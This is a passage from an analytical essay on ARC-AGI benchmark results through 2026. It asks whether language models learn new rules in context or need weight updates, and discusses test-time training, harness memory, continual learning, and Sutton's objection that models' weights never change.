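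Test-time training led again in 2025, but scores were far lower on ARC-AGI-2. The winning team, NVARC from NVIDIA, fine-tuned a model with four billion weights, using synthetic puzzles and test-time training. It scored 24.03% at a computing cost of about $0.20 per puzzle. The ARChitects came second with 16.5%, and the third team scored 12.6%.

ARC Prize allows no internet access during evaluation, so teams couldn't use commercial models such as GPT and Claude and had to use models small enough for the hardware provided. Test-time training was the best-performing approach for these smaller models in those two years, but the results don't show whether a more capable model would have needed it.

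### Small networks with little or no pretraining

Some researchers went further and dropped the language model. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small transformer that starts with random weights at test time. It trains for an hour and a half on one graphics card, using the public training puzzles and the demonstrations from the puzzles it has to solve.

Vakde's network processes demonstrations separately, with one input and its output in each training sequence. A learned vector identifies the puzzle they belong to. Anything the network learns about a puzzle's rule must therefore be stored in its weights or in that vector. This is close to the opposite of in-context learning, yet the network solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2 it solved 7%.

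Other small networks had similar results. *Less is More*, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, won first place among the papers in the 2025 contest, according to ARC Prize. Its network has seven million weights and scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, another entry, had no pretraining and fitted a separate network to each puzzle. In 2026, a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

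A system can therefore learn many of these rules through weight updates without training on any internet text. This is evidence against the idea that ARC mainly tests stored knowledge. But the fall from about 45% to below 10% suggests that the small networks had learned something fairly specific to the older puzzles.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes AlexNot, a system with no neural networks. AlexNot uses hand-written pattern detectors to guide its search for the program that best compresses the demonstrations. It solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles, taking about 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor. Combined with NVARC's 2025 system, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, more than either system alone.

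*ARCANA* (2026) also combined program search with weight updates. This small system, with 48 million weights, proposes programs and revises them over several rounds. It reached 32.5% under the 2026 contest's limits. Removing its test-time adapter lowered accuracy by 7.5%, and removing another component lowered it by 10.8%, so its performance did not depend on weight updates alone.

### What changed in 2026

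The results of the 2026 contest came out on December 4. Four teams passed 85%, the target for the grand prize, on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, compared with NVARC's 24.03% a year earlier.

The contest result shows that offline systems can solve most of ARC-AGI-2, but not whether they changed their weights to do so. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, credits the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation". Test-time adaptation could mean updating the weights for each puzzle or adapting to it in context, and Faisal does not say which winners did which.

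*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives a clearer description of one high-scoring system, which uses coding agents, meaning copies of a language model that can write files and run programs. Several agents work on a puzzle independently, each in its own workspace, writing and testing programs that turn input grids into output grids. Another agent, the refiner, then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers. The system scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private puzzles.

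The agents used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights. To fit it on the contest's four graphics cards, Frieder removed some of its internal subnetworks, stored the remaining ones at three bits per weight, and trained the compressed model to imitate the original. The time limit was twelve hours, or three minutes per puzzle if it had to cover all 240 semi-private and private puzzles.

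Frieder's abstract does not mention training on individual ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but it explicitly rules out such training only for the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. One submission did use weights from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, but that learning happened before the system started and loaded the weights. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices together, not to any single component.

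Writing programs had not always worked. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis describes three months of experiments with models that wrote Python programs for ARC-AGI-2. The final score was 1.67% on the semi-private puzzles. The basic idea was much the same as Frieder's, but checking each program helps little if the model never proposes the right one, so the difference in results must come largely from the models and how the systems used them.

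A strong model can solve unfamiliar grid puzzles with a fairly simple loop. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a system from the company Poetiq that had GPT-5.2 write code for each puzzle, ran the code, checked the result and fixed errors. The system then combined several independent runs. None of these steps changes the model's weights.

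Commercial models had beaten Chen's score months before the contest results came out. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026. By November 20, ARC Prize had added GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. All three scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The list doesn't describe methods, but developers normally serve these models with the same weights to every user, and nothing suggests that they changed the weights for each puzzle.

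So a system can solve nearly all of these puzzles without changing its weights for each one. Test-time training may still help smaller models, or models that have to answer without long reasoning. It's hard to tell from ARC-AGI-2 whether it would improve the strongest models, because GPT-6.2 has only 4.2 points left to gain. A fair comparison would give the same model equal computation for either reasoning or weight updates, and none of these results does that.

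### How unfamiliar are the puzzles now?

High scores on ARC are evidence of learning only if the rules are new to the system. The simplest concern is that a model has already seen the puzzles themselves. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected their results, since the validation puzzles are public. It is less of a concern for the semi-private puzzles and hardly a concern for the private set, on which Chen scored 91.25%.

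A more serious objection is that developers can write programs that generate millions of practice puzzles, with rules about mirroring, sliding, counting and filling shapes. After enough of this practice, a system has already trained on puzzles similar to the hidden ones. If the test is meant to measure how efficiently a system acquires a skill, a million practice puzzles should count against the system, much as years of training for a particular intelligence test would make a person's score less impressive.

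Training on synthetic puzzles affects the results. Akyürek and colleagues ran the same test-time training on two models that had been trained on different synthetic puzzles, and one solved 47.1% and the other 53.0%. The experiments with linear functions and scrambled digits also suggest that earlier training matters, since training on enough tasks of one kind produced networks that could handle new tasks of that kind. A model trained on many grid rules could be the same sort of network on a larger scale.

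But the scores don't reflect recall alone, because the model still has to work out which rule the demonstrations follow, and the private puzzles may combine familiar operations in ways that no generator produced. Combining known parts into something new falls between recognition and learning, in the terms used for the film reviews and number rules. Vakde similarly holds that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. If so, even the public training set contains all the parts a solver needs, and the difficulty lies in putting them together.

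In its analysis of the 2025 contest, ARC Prize went further and argued that the performance of reasoning systems depends on how well the underlying model's knowledge covers the kind of task. The poor results of small networks on ARC-AGI-2 and the failure of the early program writers fit this claim. AlexNot partly fits it too, because its relevant knowledge came from hand-written pattern detectors.

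Still, the finding is hard to test with these scores, because newer models usually know more and also reason better, and either could explain an improvement. People rely on knowledge too: someone who solves an ARC puzzle without training has had a lifetime of practice with objects, edges and symmetry, and Chollet deliberately chose rules that draw on it. So needing some relevant knowledge doesn't show that a model isn't learning. The objection holds only if models need far more practice on the same kind of puzzle than people do, and the commercial developers have not published how much practice their models had.

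Changing the format is a better check than adding another set of hidden grids, because practice on the old format should help less. ARC Prize changed it in March 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the demonstrations with interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

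## Can models learn an unfamiliar game from context alone?

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best models scored below 1% on its games. By November, one had scored 100%. Much of the rise came from better models, but a large part came from changing what a given model could retain between moves.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize set up a small studio to make the games by hand, and its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the design. On each turn, the player sees a grid of up to 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and chooses an action, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The rules rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and the designers avoided numbers, letters and conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine rules the player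 has already met.

The designers also checked that games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions. They ran random players for up to a million steps to make sure nobody could pass the later levels by luck. Twenty-five games are public, and ARC Prize keeps others hidden for its official scores.

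An ordinary ARC puzzle comes with demonstrations that reveal the rule, but in a game the player has to produce the evidence. The frames before and after each action work like a demonstration of what that action does. The dataset D in the earlier definition of a learning algorithm then consists of the model's own experience, so its quality depends on the model's choices. For example, pressing the same key ten times against a wall teaches very little. The player also has to guess the goal, because the game gives hardly any feedback except when a level ends.

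The score compares the number of actions the model used, a, with a baseline h from people playing for the first time. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gives the formula for one level as

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25% for the level, and one that needs three times as many gets 11%. Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the weights run from one to six, so a model that passes only the first level at the human pace scores 1/21, or about 5%.

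Thinking, writing programs and simulating the game don't lower a model's score, so the score measures how much experience the model needs, not how much computation it uses. A score of 100% is well above typical human play. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### How early models failed

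In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize wrote out a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning in 160 runs, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common failure was identifying what an action did without working out the general rule. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. By the sixth step, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key turned the container and another dipped it, but it never connected these two facts and scored zero.

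The models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules from those games. This resembles the film-review experiments, where a strong prior from pretraining persisted despite contrary evidence in the prompt.

Models sometimes passed a level without learning its rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while acting on the wrong theory that clicking teleported its character. The theory happened to work there, but the second level required pushing objects and matching shapes. The model kept the same theory and never recovered.

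The two models made different mistakes. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on one explanation too early and act on it confidently, whereas GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right explanation among many others but didn't commit to it.

A similar problem remained later in the year in a smaller open model, a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) reports that the model stated rules for the public games without testing them. More testing would not necessarily fix this, because experiments use up actions, checks use up computation and longer descriptions fill the context.

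### Remembering earlier reasoning

Some of these failures may have come from the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, what it remembers and how it acts. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games. OpenAI examined its attempts and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

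OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning from turn to turn, and it replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model's software summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. The weights were the same in both tests.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use no provider-specific settings, to keep the comparison between models fair. It now publishes results from two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and compacts long conversations.

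| Model | Released in 2026 | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal reported the Standard scores of the three later models. ARC Prize lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. Since the model's Standard score is 81.2%, the higher score presumably comes from the adapter.

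The Standard column shows that the models themselves improved, gaining 55 points from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in about two months. But news reports often compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those scores come from different harnesses.

GPT-6 Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks, show how much the harness matters.

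| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard harness, more thinking per move helped a lot, probably because the model had to reconstruct so much on each turn. With the adapter, extra thinking made almost no difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% there even with reasoning effort set to "none", according to TNW. That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the adapter's benefit may come from keeping a fuller record of the game.

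A model with fixed weights computes its next action from its context, so an observation or conclusion that is no longer there can't affect what the model does, even if the model understood it ten moves earlier. The low Standard scores are therefore poor evidence that a model can't infer a game's rules, because they partly measure how well it chooses what to write down. The adapter preserves the model's reasoning state, much as people remember what they were thinking, so it is the better test of whether fixed weights are enough for learning. However, outsiders can't read that state.

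With their memory intact, the best models seem to learn rules, not just lucky sequences of moves. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra described the games as short logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game state. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

### Rules kept in files

A model can also write what it learns to storage outside its context and read it back later. Frieder built such a system for the 2026 contest, using Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Each agent tests a guess about the rules with a short batch of actions. It records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which remain available when the context fills up and the agent has to start a new one. The system does not train the model's weights on the test games.

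Keeping the rejected guesses is useful because extra actions lower the score. If a level takes people 20 actions, a model that also finishes in 20 gets full marks. If it uses ten more actions to retest guesses it had already rejected, its score for the level falls to (20/30)², or 44%.

Frieder's best submission scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard, running on one graphics card with a nine-hour limit. The winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, according to Faisal. After six hours, one of Frieder's submissions switched to weights trained with reinforcement learning, but that training had not used the test games.

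Banwait's system used the same open model and type of graphics card but scored only 16.53 on the contest's hidden games. Some of the difference may come from how the two systems kept their notes, but Frieder had also retrained the compressed model and changed the software that runs it, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the files.

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models*, ran a more controlled comparison on the 25 public games. All the agents could use files and run code, but their instructions differed. One kept a written description of the game. Others had to write a program that simulated it, with or without prompts to simplify the program. The most elaborate version also replayed its past actions in the simulation and checked that every predicted frame matched the recorded one. This check can reveal a wrong rule without using up an action, but it can't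 show that a rule will hold in new situations.

With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the version with replay checks always ranked first, sometimes narrowly, and used far more resources. Using a stronger model or higher reasoning effort often improved the score more than changing the design did. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort needed only the written description to complete every level in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The same model had scored 13.3% on those games in the official harness.

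*Schema* (2026) reports a larger effect of design. Its harness also has the model write and test a program for each game. With it, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed all 25 public games, compared with 14 and 15 respectively in their ordinary coding tools. Rodionov's simplest agent also completed all 25, although it ran in Codex, one of those ordinary tools. It may therefore matter a great deal whether the instructions ask the model to maintain an explicit account of the rules, though the two studies differed in other ways too.

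These results on public games are weaker evidence of learning than the official scores. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games, so Rodionov claims only that the public set has become too easy. Favourable procedures can also raise reported scores. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a second model or a higher effort setting to rerun games that scored below 80, and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its harness raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, but this compares the model's official score of 30.16% with the company's own result on public games.

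### Is the difficulty in seeing the game?

Banwait argued in November 2026 that models fail at these games mainly because they misperceive the grid, and that planning is a smaller problem. A harness normally gives the model each frame as text, in a long series of numbers representing colours. Two cells that touch vertically may be 64 numbers apart, so the model has to reconstruct the shapes before it can work out the rules.

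Banwait tested this with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the opening level of one game, where people need about ten actions.

| What the model received | Actions |
|---|---|
| Numbers for the colours | 200 to 300, without finishing |
| An image of the grid | 12 to 24 |
| An image and a description of its parts | 12 |
| The same, with the ability to run Python | 6 |

The differences are large, but this was a single trial of one model on one level. In a second test, the model failed a harder level using screenshots alone and passed it in six actions with a written briefing. The briefing described both the screen and how the game worked, so the model didn't have to discover the rules. The test shows that the model could plan once it knew the rules, but not whether it had failed earlier because it misread the screenshots or because it couldn't learn the rules from them.

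The evidence from whole games is weaker. Banwait's system uses ordinary code to find objects, enclosures and symmetries in each frame. On the public games, it scored 59.4% without a briefing based on this analysis and 63.5% with one, a much smaller gain than the single level suggests. The code reconstructed the grids of 23 other games perfectly, but its guesses about the objects' purposes, which a player has to work out by acting, were right only 6% to 50% of the time.

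OpenAI's experiment also suggests that perception isn't the main obstacle for stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol received every frame as text in both harnesses, yet its score tripled when it could remember more. Poor perception probably holds back some models and could cause the false analogies with Tetris and Breakout that ARC Prize observed. But a model that perceives the grid accurately still has to learn what its actions do.

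### Pretraining or post-training?

All the models with high scores had training beyond pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and doesn't say how much each contributed to playing games.

Reinforcement learning could plausibly teach much of what ARC-AGI-3 requires. A model that is rewarded for fixing software has to try something, read the error message, revise its idea and try again, often over hundreds of steps. OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning retained and long conversations summarised, and the adapter presents the games in the same way. The models' ability to benefit from that memory may therefore come partly from post-training. This would still be meta-learning, but the outer loop would include rewarded practice as well as text prediction.

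Practice on similar games is another possible source. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers' models have already trained on material from the older grid puzzles, deliberately or not. Gemini 3 correctly used ARC's code for matching numbers to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. There is no comparable public evidence for the games, and the hidden games should be harder to prepare for. But developers could generate practice games much as they generate practice puzzles, and they haven't published what training data they used.

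Comparing a base model with its post-trained version in the same harness would help to separate these explanations, but no published results do this for ARC-AGI-3. *ARC-AGI-3* says that "base LLMs" still perform poorly on the original ARC puzzles and concludes that they can only retrieve and interpolate patterns from training. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, however, the term covers general-purpose models that answer without extended reasoning, and these have usually had post-training. The comparison is therefore about how long a model reasons before answering, not about pretraining. GPT-6 Astra's 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none" doesn't isolate pretraining either, because that setting leaves the post-trained weights in place.

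True comparisons of base and post-trained models come from much simpler tasks, such as the experiments with flipped labels and coin flips. In these experiments, base models learned something from their context, and post-training changed how strongly models responded to the evidence and how fast they discounted it. But the experiments supplied the evidence, so they don't test whether a base model could explore a game and find the evidence for itself.

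Even a direct comparison on the games would be hard to interpret. A base model continues text and hasn't been trained to issue commands or use tools, so it might score zero because it never played properly. Researchers could first fine-tune it on the command format alone, but they would have to make sure this training didn't also teach it how to explore.

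## What does learning in context lack compared with changing the weights?

A model that has worked out a game's rules has to discover them again if it restarts with an empty context. *Nested Learning* compares this with anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones.

Changing the weights has drawbacks of its own, though.

| | In the context | In the weights |
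|---|---|---|
| How long the learning lasts | Until the context ends, unless software saves the text and restores it | Until later training overwrites it |
| How much fits | What the context window holds | An amount that grows with the number of weights |
| Cost of adding something | Very low | High, since developers have to train the model and check the result |
| Cost of each use | The model has to process the material again | Almost nothing extra |
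| Removing something | Delete the text | Difficult |

A model may not be able to use its whole context window effectively. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) cites a finding that even models with 128,000-token windows effectively use only about 20,000 tokens.

Whether reading material in context takes less computation than training on it depends on how often the model needs the material. Suppose the model has to answer 1,000 separate questions about a 50,000-token manual. If it reads the manual each time, it processes 50 million tokens. Training on the manual ten times takes 500,000 tokens, and training needs roughly three times as much computation per token as reading, so this is equivalent to reading 1.5 million tokens. Developers can narrow the gap by processing the manual once, then storing and reusing the results. For a single question, training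 takes about 30 times as much computation as reading. The comparison assumes that ten rounds of training would teach the model to answer the questions, which is far from certain.

### The same facts in context and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared in-context learning with fine-tuning using invented facts that no model could have seen in pretraining. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its context. Then they asked it questions whose answers followed from the documents but did not appear in them.

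| Test | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a description | The documents state which film Daphne Barrington directed, and the question asks who directed it | Nearly perfect in context, near zero after fine-tuning |
| Reverse a comparison | If femp are more dangerous than glon, are glon more or less dangerous than femp? | Better in context, by a smaller margin |
| Combine two statements | All glon are yomp and all troff are glon, so all troff are yomp | Much better in context, though fine-tuning beat guessing |
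| Draw conclusions about a category from its parent category alone | If the documents say only that a creature is a kind of bird, does it have wings? | Hardly better in context |

On the first test, fine-tuning did worse than guessing. The training data also contained other celebrities whose names sometimes came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always chose one of those names, whatever the question.

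The difference probably arises because fine-tuning on a sentence that begins with a name makes the description more probable after the name, but does not make the name more probable after the description. When the sentence is in the context, the model can find the description and retrieve the name beside it. It can also apply what it learned in pretraining about how such statements relate to one another.

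Fine-tuned models generalized more flexibly when the facts belonged to a larger structure. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, kept the relations between them, and replaced the words with nonsense. A model fine-tuned on this data answered some reversed questions correctly. Other facts in the data may have helped it infer the answers indirectly. For example, training on "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" gives a model a hint that an eagle is a bird.

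They then used the model's in-context ability to improve the training data. They had a model rephrase and reverse each sentence. They also gave it the whole dataset and asked what followed from each document in turn. Fine-tuning on the original documents plus these inferences closed the gap on the celebrity test, and in many other tests the fine-tuned model did better than the one with the documents in its context. The added text only stated conclusions that the documents already implied, but this made those conclusions easier to use, much as a person can learn something by thinking it over.

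Context may even interfere with learning in the weights. Fine-tuning on the enlarged data worked better when each sentence was a separate training example. If a document states a fact twice, the model can predict the second statement from the first, so the error on the second is small and hardly changes the weights. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that splitting the documents avoids this.

The advantage of context has limits. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse on some tests in context than after fine-tuning, including the one that combined two statements. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words greatly reduced accuracy in context. With the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the context, partly because longer contexts caused interference. In a preliminary experiment with an invented procedure for transforming formulas,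 context worked better when there were few examples, but only fine-tuning kept improving as examples were added. All these results come from Gemini 1.5 models, and newer models may behave differently.

### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks that language models don't learn in the proper sense. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he argued that an animal acts, sees what happens and changes as a result, whereas a language model has learned what a person would say. The model can state a prediction if asked, but in his view unexpected events don't surprise it or change it.

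He also argues that the world is too big for developers to teach a model everything in advance. A new employee becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues, and no training set contains this information. He says a system that learned continually would store it in the weights.

Patel replied that models do change course in context. For example, partway through a maths problem, a model may write that its approach is wrong and try another. About a week later, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argued that models already show something like human continual learning within their context windows. This ability arose without anyone designing it, because training rewarded models for handling long sequences. If information could pass from one window to the next, models might learn to be equally flexible over longer periods. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard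 Sutton* adds that the system around the language model could learn continually instead of the model itself.

In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton heard that assistants keep memories of their users and learn in context. He answered, "Their weights never change." Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, conceded that new context changes a model's state and therefore its next prediction, but said that a learner must be able to update its weights too.

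The evidence from games counts against Sutton's claim that these models don't change in response to events. When the best models in ARC-AGI-3 press a key, see an unexpected result and abandon their theory of the rules, they have learned from the consequences of their own actions. This learning happens in text and activations rather than in the weights, but that makes no difference within a single game.

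Sutton is right about retention, but how much this matters depends on what software can save and put back.

### A stream of returning puzzles

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) measured retention by giving learners a series of 200 grid puzzles based on ARC-AGI-1. The series used 25 rules, and each rule came up eight times with new grids, often after a long gap. A learner could submit an answer or ask for a demonstration. The penalty was one point for each wrong answer or demonstration and 16 points for failing a puzzle.

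After the series, they froze each learner and tested it on 100 new puzzles that used the same 25 rules, and on 100 puzzles with rules it had not met. They compared its costs with those of the same learner when they wiped its memory before every puzzle:

saving = (cost with wiped memory − cost with memory) / cost with wiped memory

For example, if a learner spends ten points per puzzle with its memory wiped and six with its memory intact, the saving is 40%. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion weights.

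| What the learner kept | Saving on known rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Notes it chose to write | −1% | −1% |
| Every demonstration it had asked for | 37% | −1% |
| A program for each rule, tested on the demonstrations | 65% | 3% |
| Changes to its weights | 57% | 29% |

The figures from −1% to 3% are indistinguishable from zero. So on known rules, the model's own notes were worse than replaying old demonstrations.

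Poor retrieval was one cause. A stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, wrote down a rule for every puzzle, but its harness showed it only six notes at a time and chose them before the puzzle was known. The model saw the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when a puzzle's rule returned. When Lenton and colleagues told GLM to write, test and reuse a program for each rule, it saved 74% on known rules. Stored text can therefore preserve a solution well if the model saves the right information and can find it again.

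But no form of stored text measurably helped with new rules, even though the old and new puzzles shared basic operations that useful notes could have described. Changing the weights did help. During the series, Lenton and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen to imitate what GLM would have done in the situations Qwen had reached. Of the 100 puzzles with new rules, Qwen went from solving 18 to between 47 and 52. Part of this gain came from learning to operate the harness, since untrained Qwen could solve 31 in a simpler set-up with no coding tools. The rest suggests that it also got better at the puzzles themselves.

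This result supports Sutton's case for changing weights, but not his view of how systems should learn. Qwen learned by copying a stronger model, which had also read expert advice, whereas Sutton wants systems to learn from the consequences of their own actions. The team's first attempts to train Qwen without a teacher failed, including one that used rewards. But the stronger teacher doesn't fully explain why changing the weights worked better than writing notes, because GLM's notes didn't help Qwen with new rules either. Most runs used fairly small models on the easiest of the benchmark's three puzzle sets, so a more capable model might write notes that transfer better.

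### Stored notes and trained weights

Xu and colleagues argued in April 2026 that such notes should not count as memory in the full sense. They compare the notes to a diary, whose lessons help only when its owner consults it, while a lesson someone has absorbed is available everywhere. An agent with thousands of notes still runs the same model in every session.

They support this with a theorem about combining concepts. Suppose a field has k concepts and each task combines two of them, which gives N = k(k − 1)/2 possible pairs. A model with fixed weights has notes on n pairs and gets all of those right. On the other pairs, its accuracy is at most a. Its overall accuracy is then at most

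n/N + (1 − n/N)a

Suppose there are N pairs of concepts, and the model's accuracy is a on pairs it has no notes about. To reach a higher overall accuracy T, it needs notes on at least N(T − a)/(1 − a) pairs. With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs, so if a is 60% and the target is 90%, the model needs notes on at least 3,713 of them. With 200 concepts, it needs notes on at least 14,925. A system that learns the rule for combining concepts in its weights may need far fewer examples, because that number depends on how complicated the rule is.

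The argument depends heavily on the value of a. If a model can infer the rule from its notes, a rises, and once it reaches the target the theorem no longer applies, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Claude 3 Opus's success with random numerical functions suggests that a can be high for some kinds of rule. The theorem also assumes a training method that reliably finds the right rule, but the Gemini experiments show that a model can fail even to reverse a sentence after ordinary fine-tuning. The theorem therefore describes conditions under which changing the weights would work better, but doesn't show how common those conditions are. Xu and colleagues did not experimentally compare the two methods on leading models with equal computing budgets.

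However clever a model's inferences from the notes in its context are, it can't make them once the notes are gone.

Xu and colleagues recommend using both notes and weight changes, by analogy with a theory of the brain in which the hippocampus stores episodes quickly and the cortex slowly extracts general knowledge from them. Notes suit recent, private or changing information, because people can inspect and delete them. A separate process would choose lessons worth keeping, train them into the weights, and check that the model hadn't become worse at anything else. No one has made this work reliably in the largest models. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on new material damages what it learned earlier. Sutton thinks this can be cured by giving each weight its own learning rate and regularly adding new random units to the network. He and Javed hope to combine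 these ideas within a couple of years, and Javed expects that a language model would need them from the start of its training.

### Memories that change at different speeds

*Nested Learning* distinguishes context from weights by how fast each changes. A transformer's attention takes in every new token, while its feed-forward weights stop changing when training ends. On this view, pretraining is in-context learning with the whole training dataset as its context. Test-time training also counts as in-context learning, because the system discards what it has learned when it moves to another task.

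This view suggests adding memories that change at intermediate speeds. The proposed design replaces each feed-forward part with a chain of blocks that update their weights at different intervals. For instance, one block might update every 500 tokens, another every 10,000 and a third every 200,000. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they have learned. The slower blocks may still hold that information, and some of it can return to the fast ones.

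To test the idea, Behrouz and colleagues at Google converted two Llama 3 models, with three and eight billion weights, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The models then had to classify customers' requests and encyclopedia entries as new categories were added, until there were between 70 and 150. The converted models did better than established methods for continual learning, and were more accurate than the original models, which had the same extra training but relied on context alone.

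These results support the claim that intermediate memories can add something to a context window. But a model can sort short texts by matching them to similar examples, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether this design would help a model improve at unfamiliar kinds of problem, as weight training did in *Continual-ARC*.

### Can a learner that forgets be general?

Under Kirsch and colleagues' definition, a general-purpose learner has to improve with data on many kinds of task, but it doesn't have to retain what it learned from one task when it starts the next. Least squares and TabPFN retain nothing between datasets. Similarly, a person with anterograde amnesia can still follow an argument or solve a new puzzle. A model that loses what it learned in context when the context ends can therefore still be general in what it can learn.

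A model learning in context can build on what it has learned only through the text it carries forward. In *Continual-ARC*, that text preserved solutions to old puzzles but didn't make the model better at new ones. This limitation hardly matters for a task that fits in one context, but is much more important in Sutton's example of the new employee, who after a year remembers past cases and has usually become quicker at understanding new ones.
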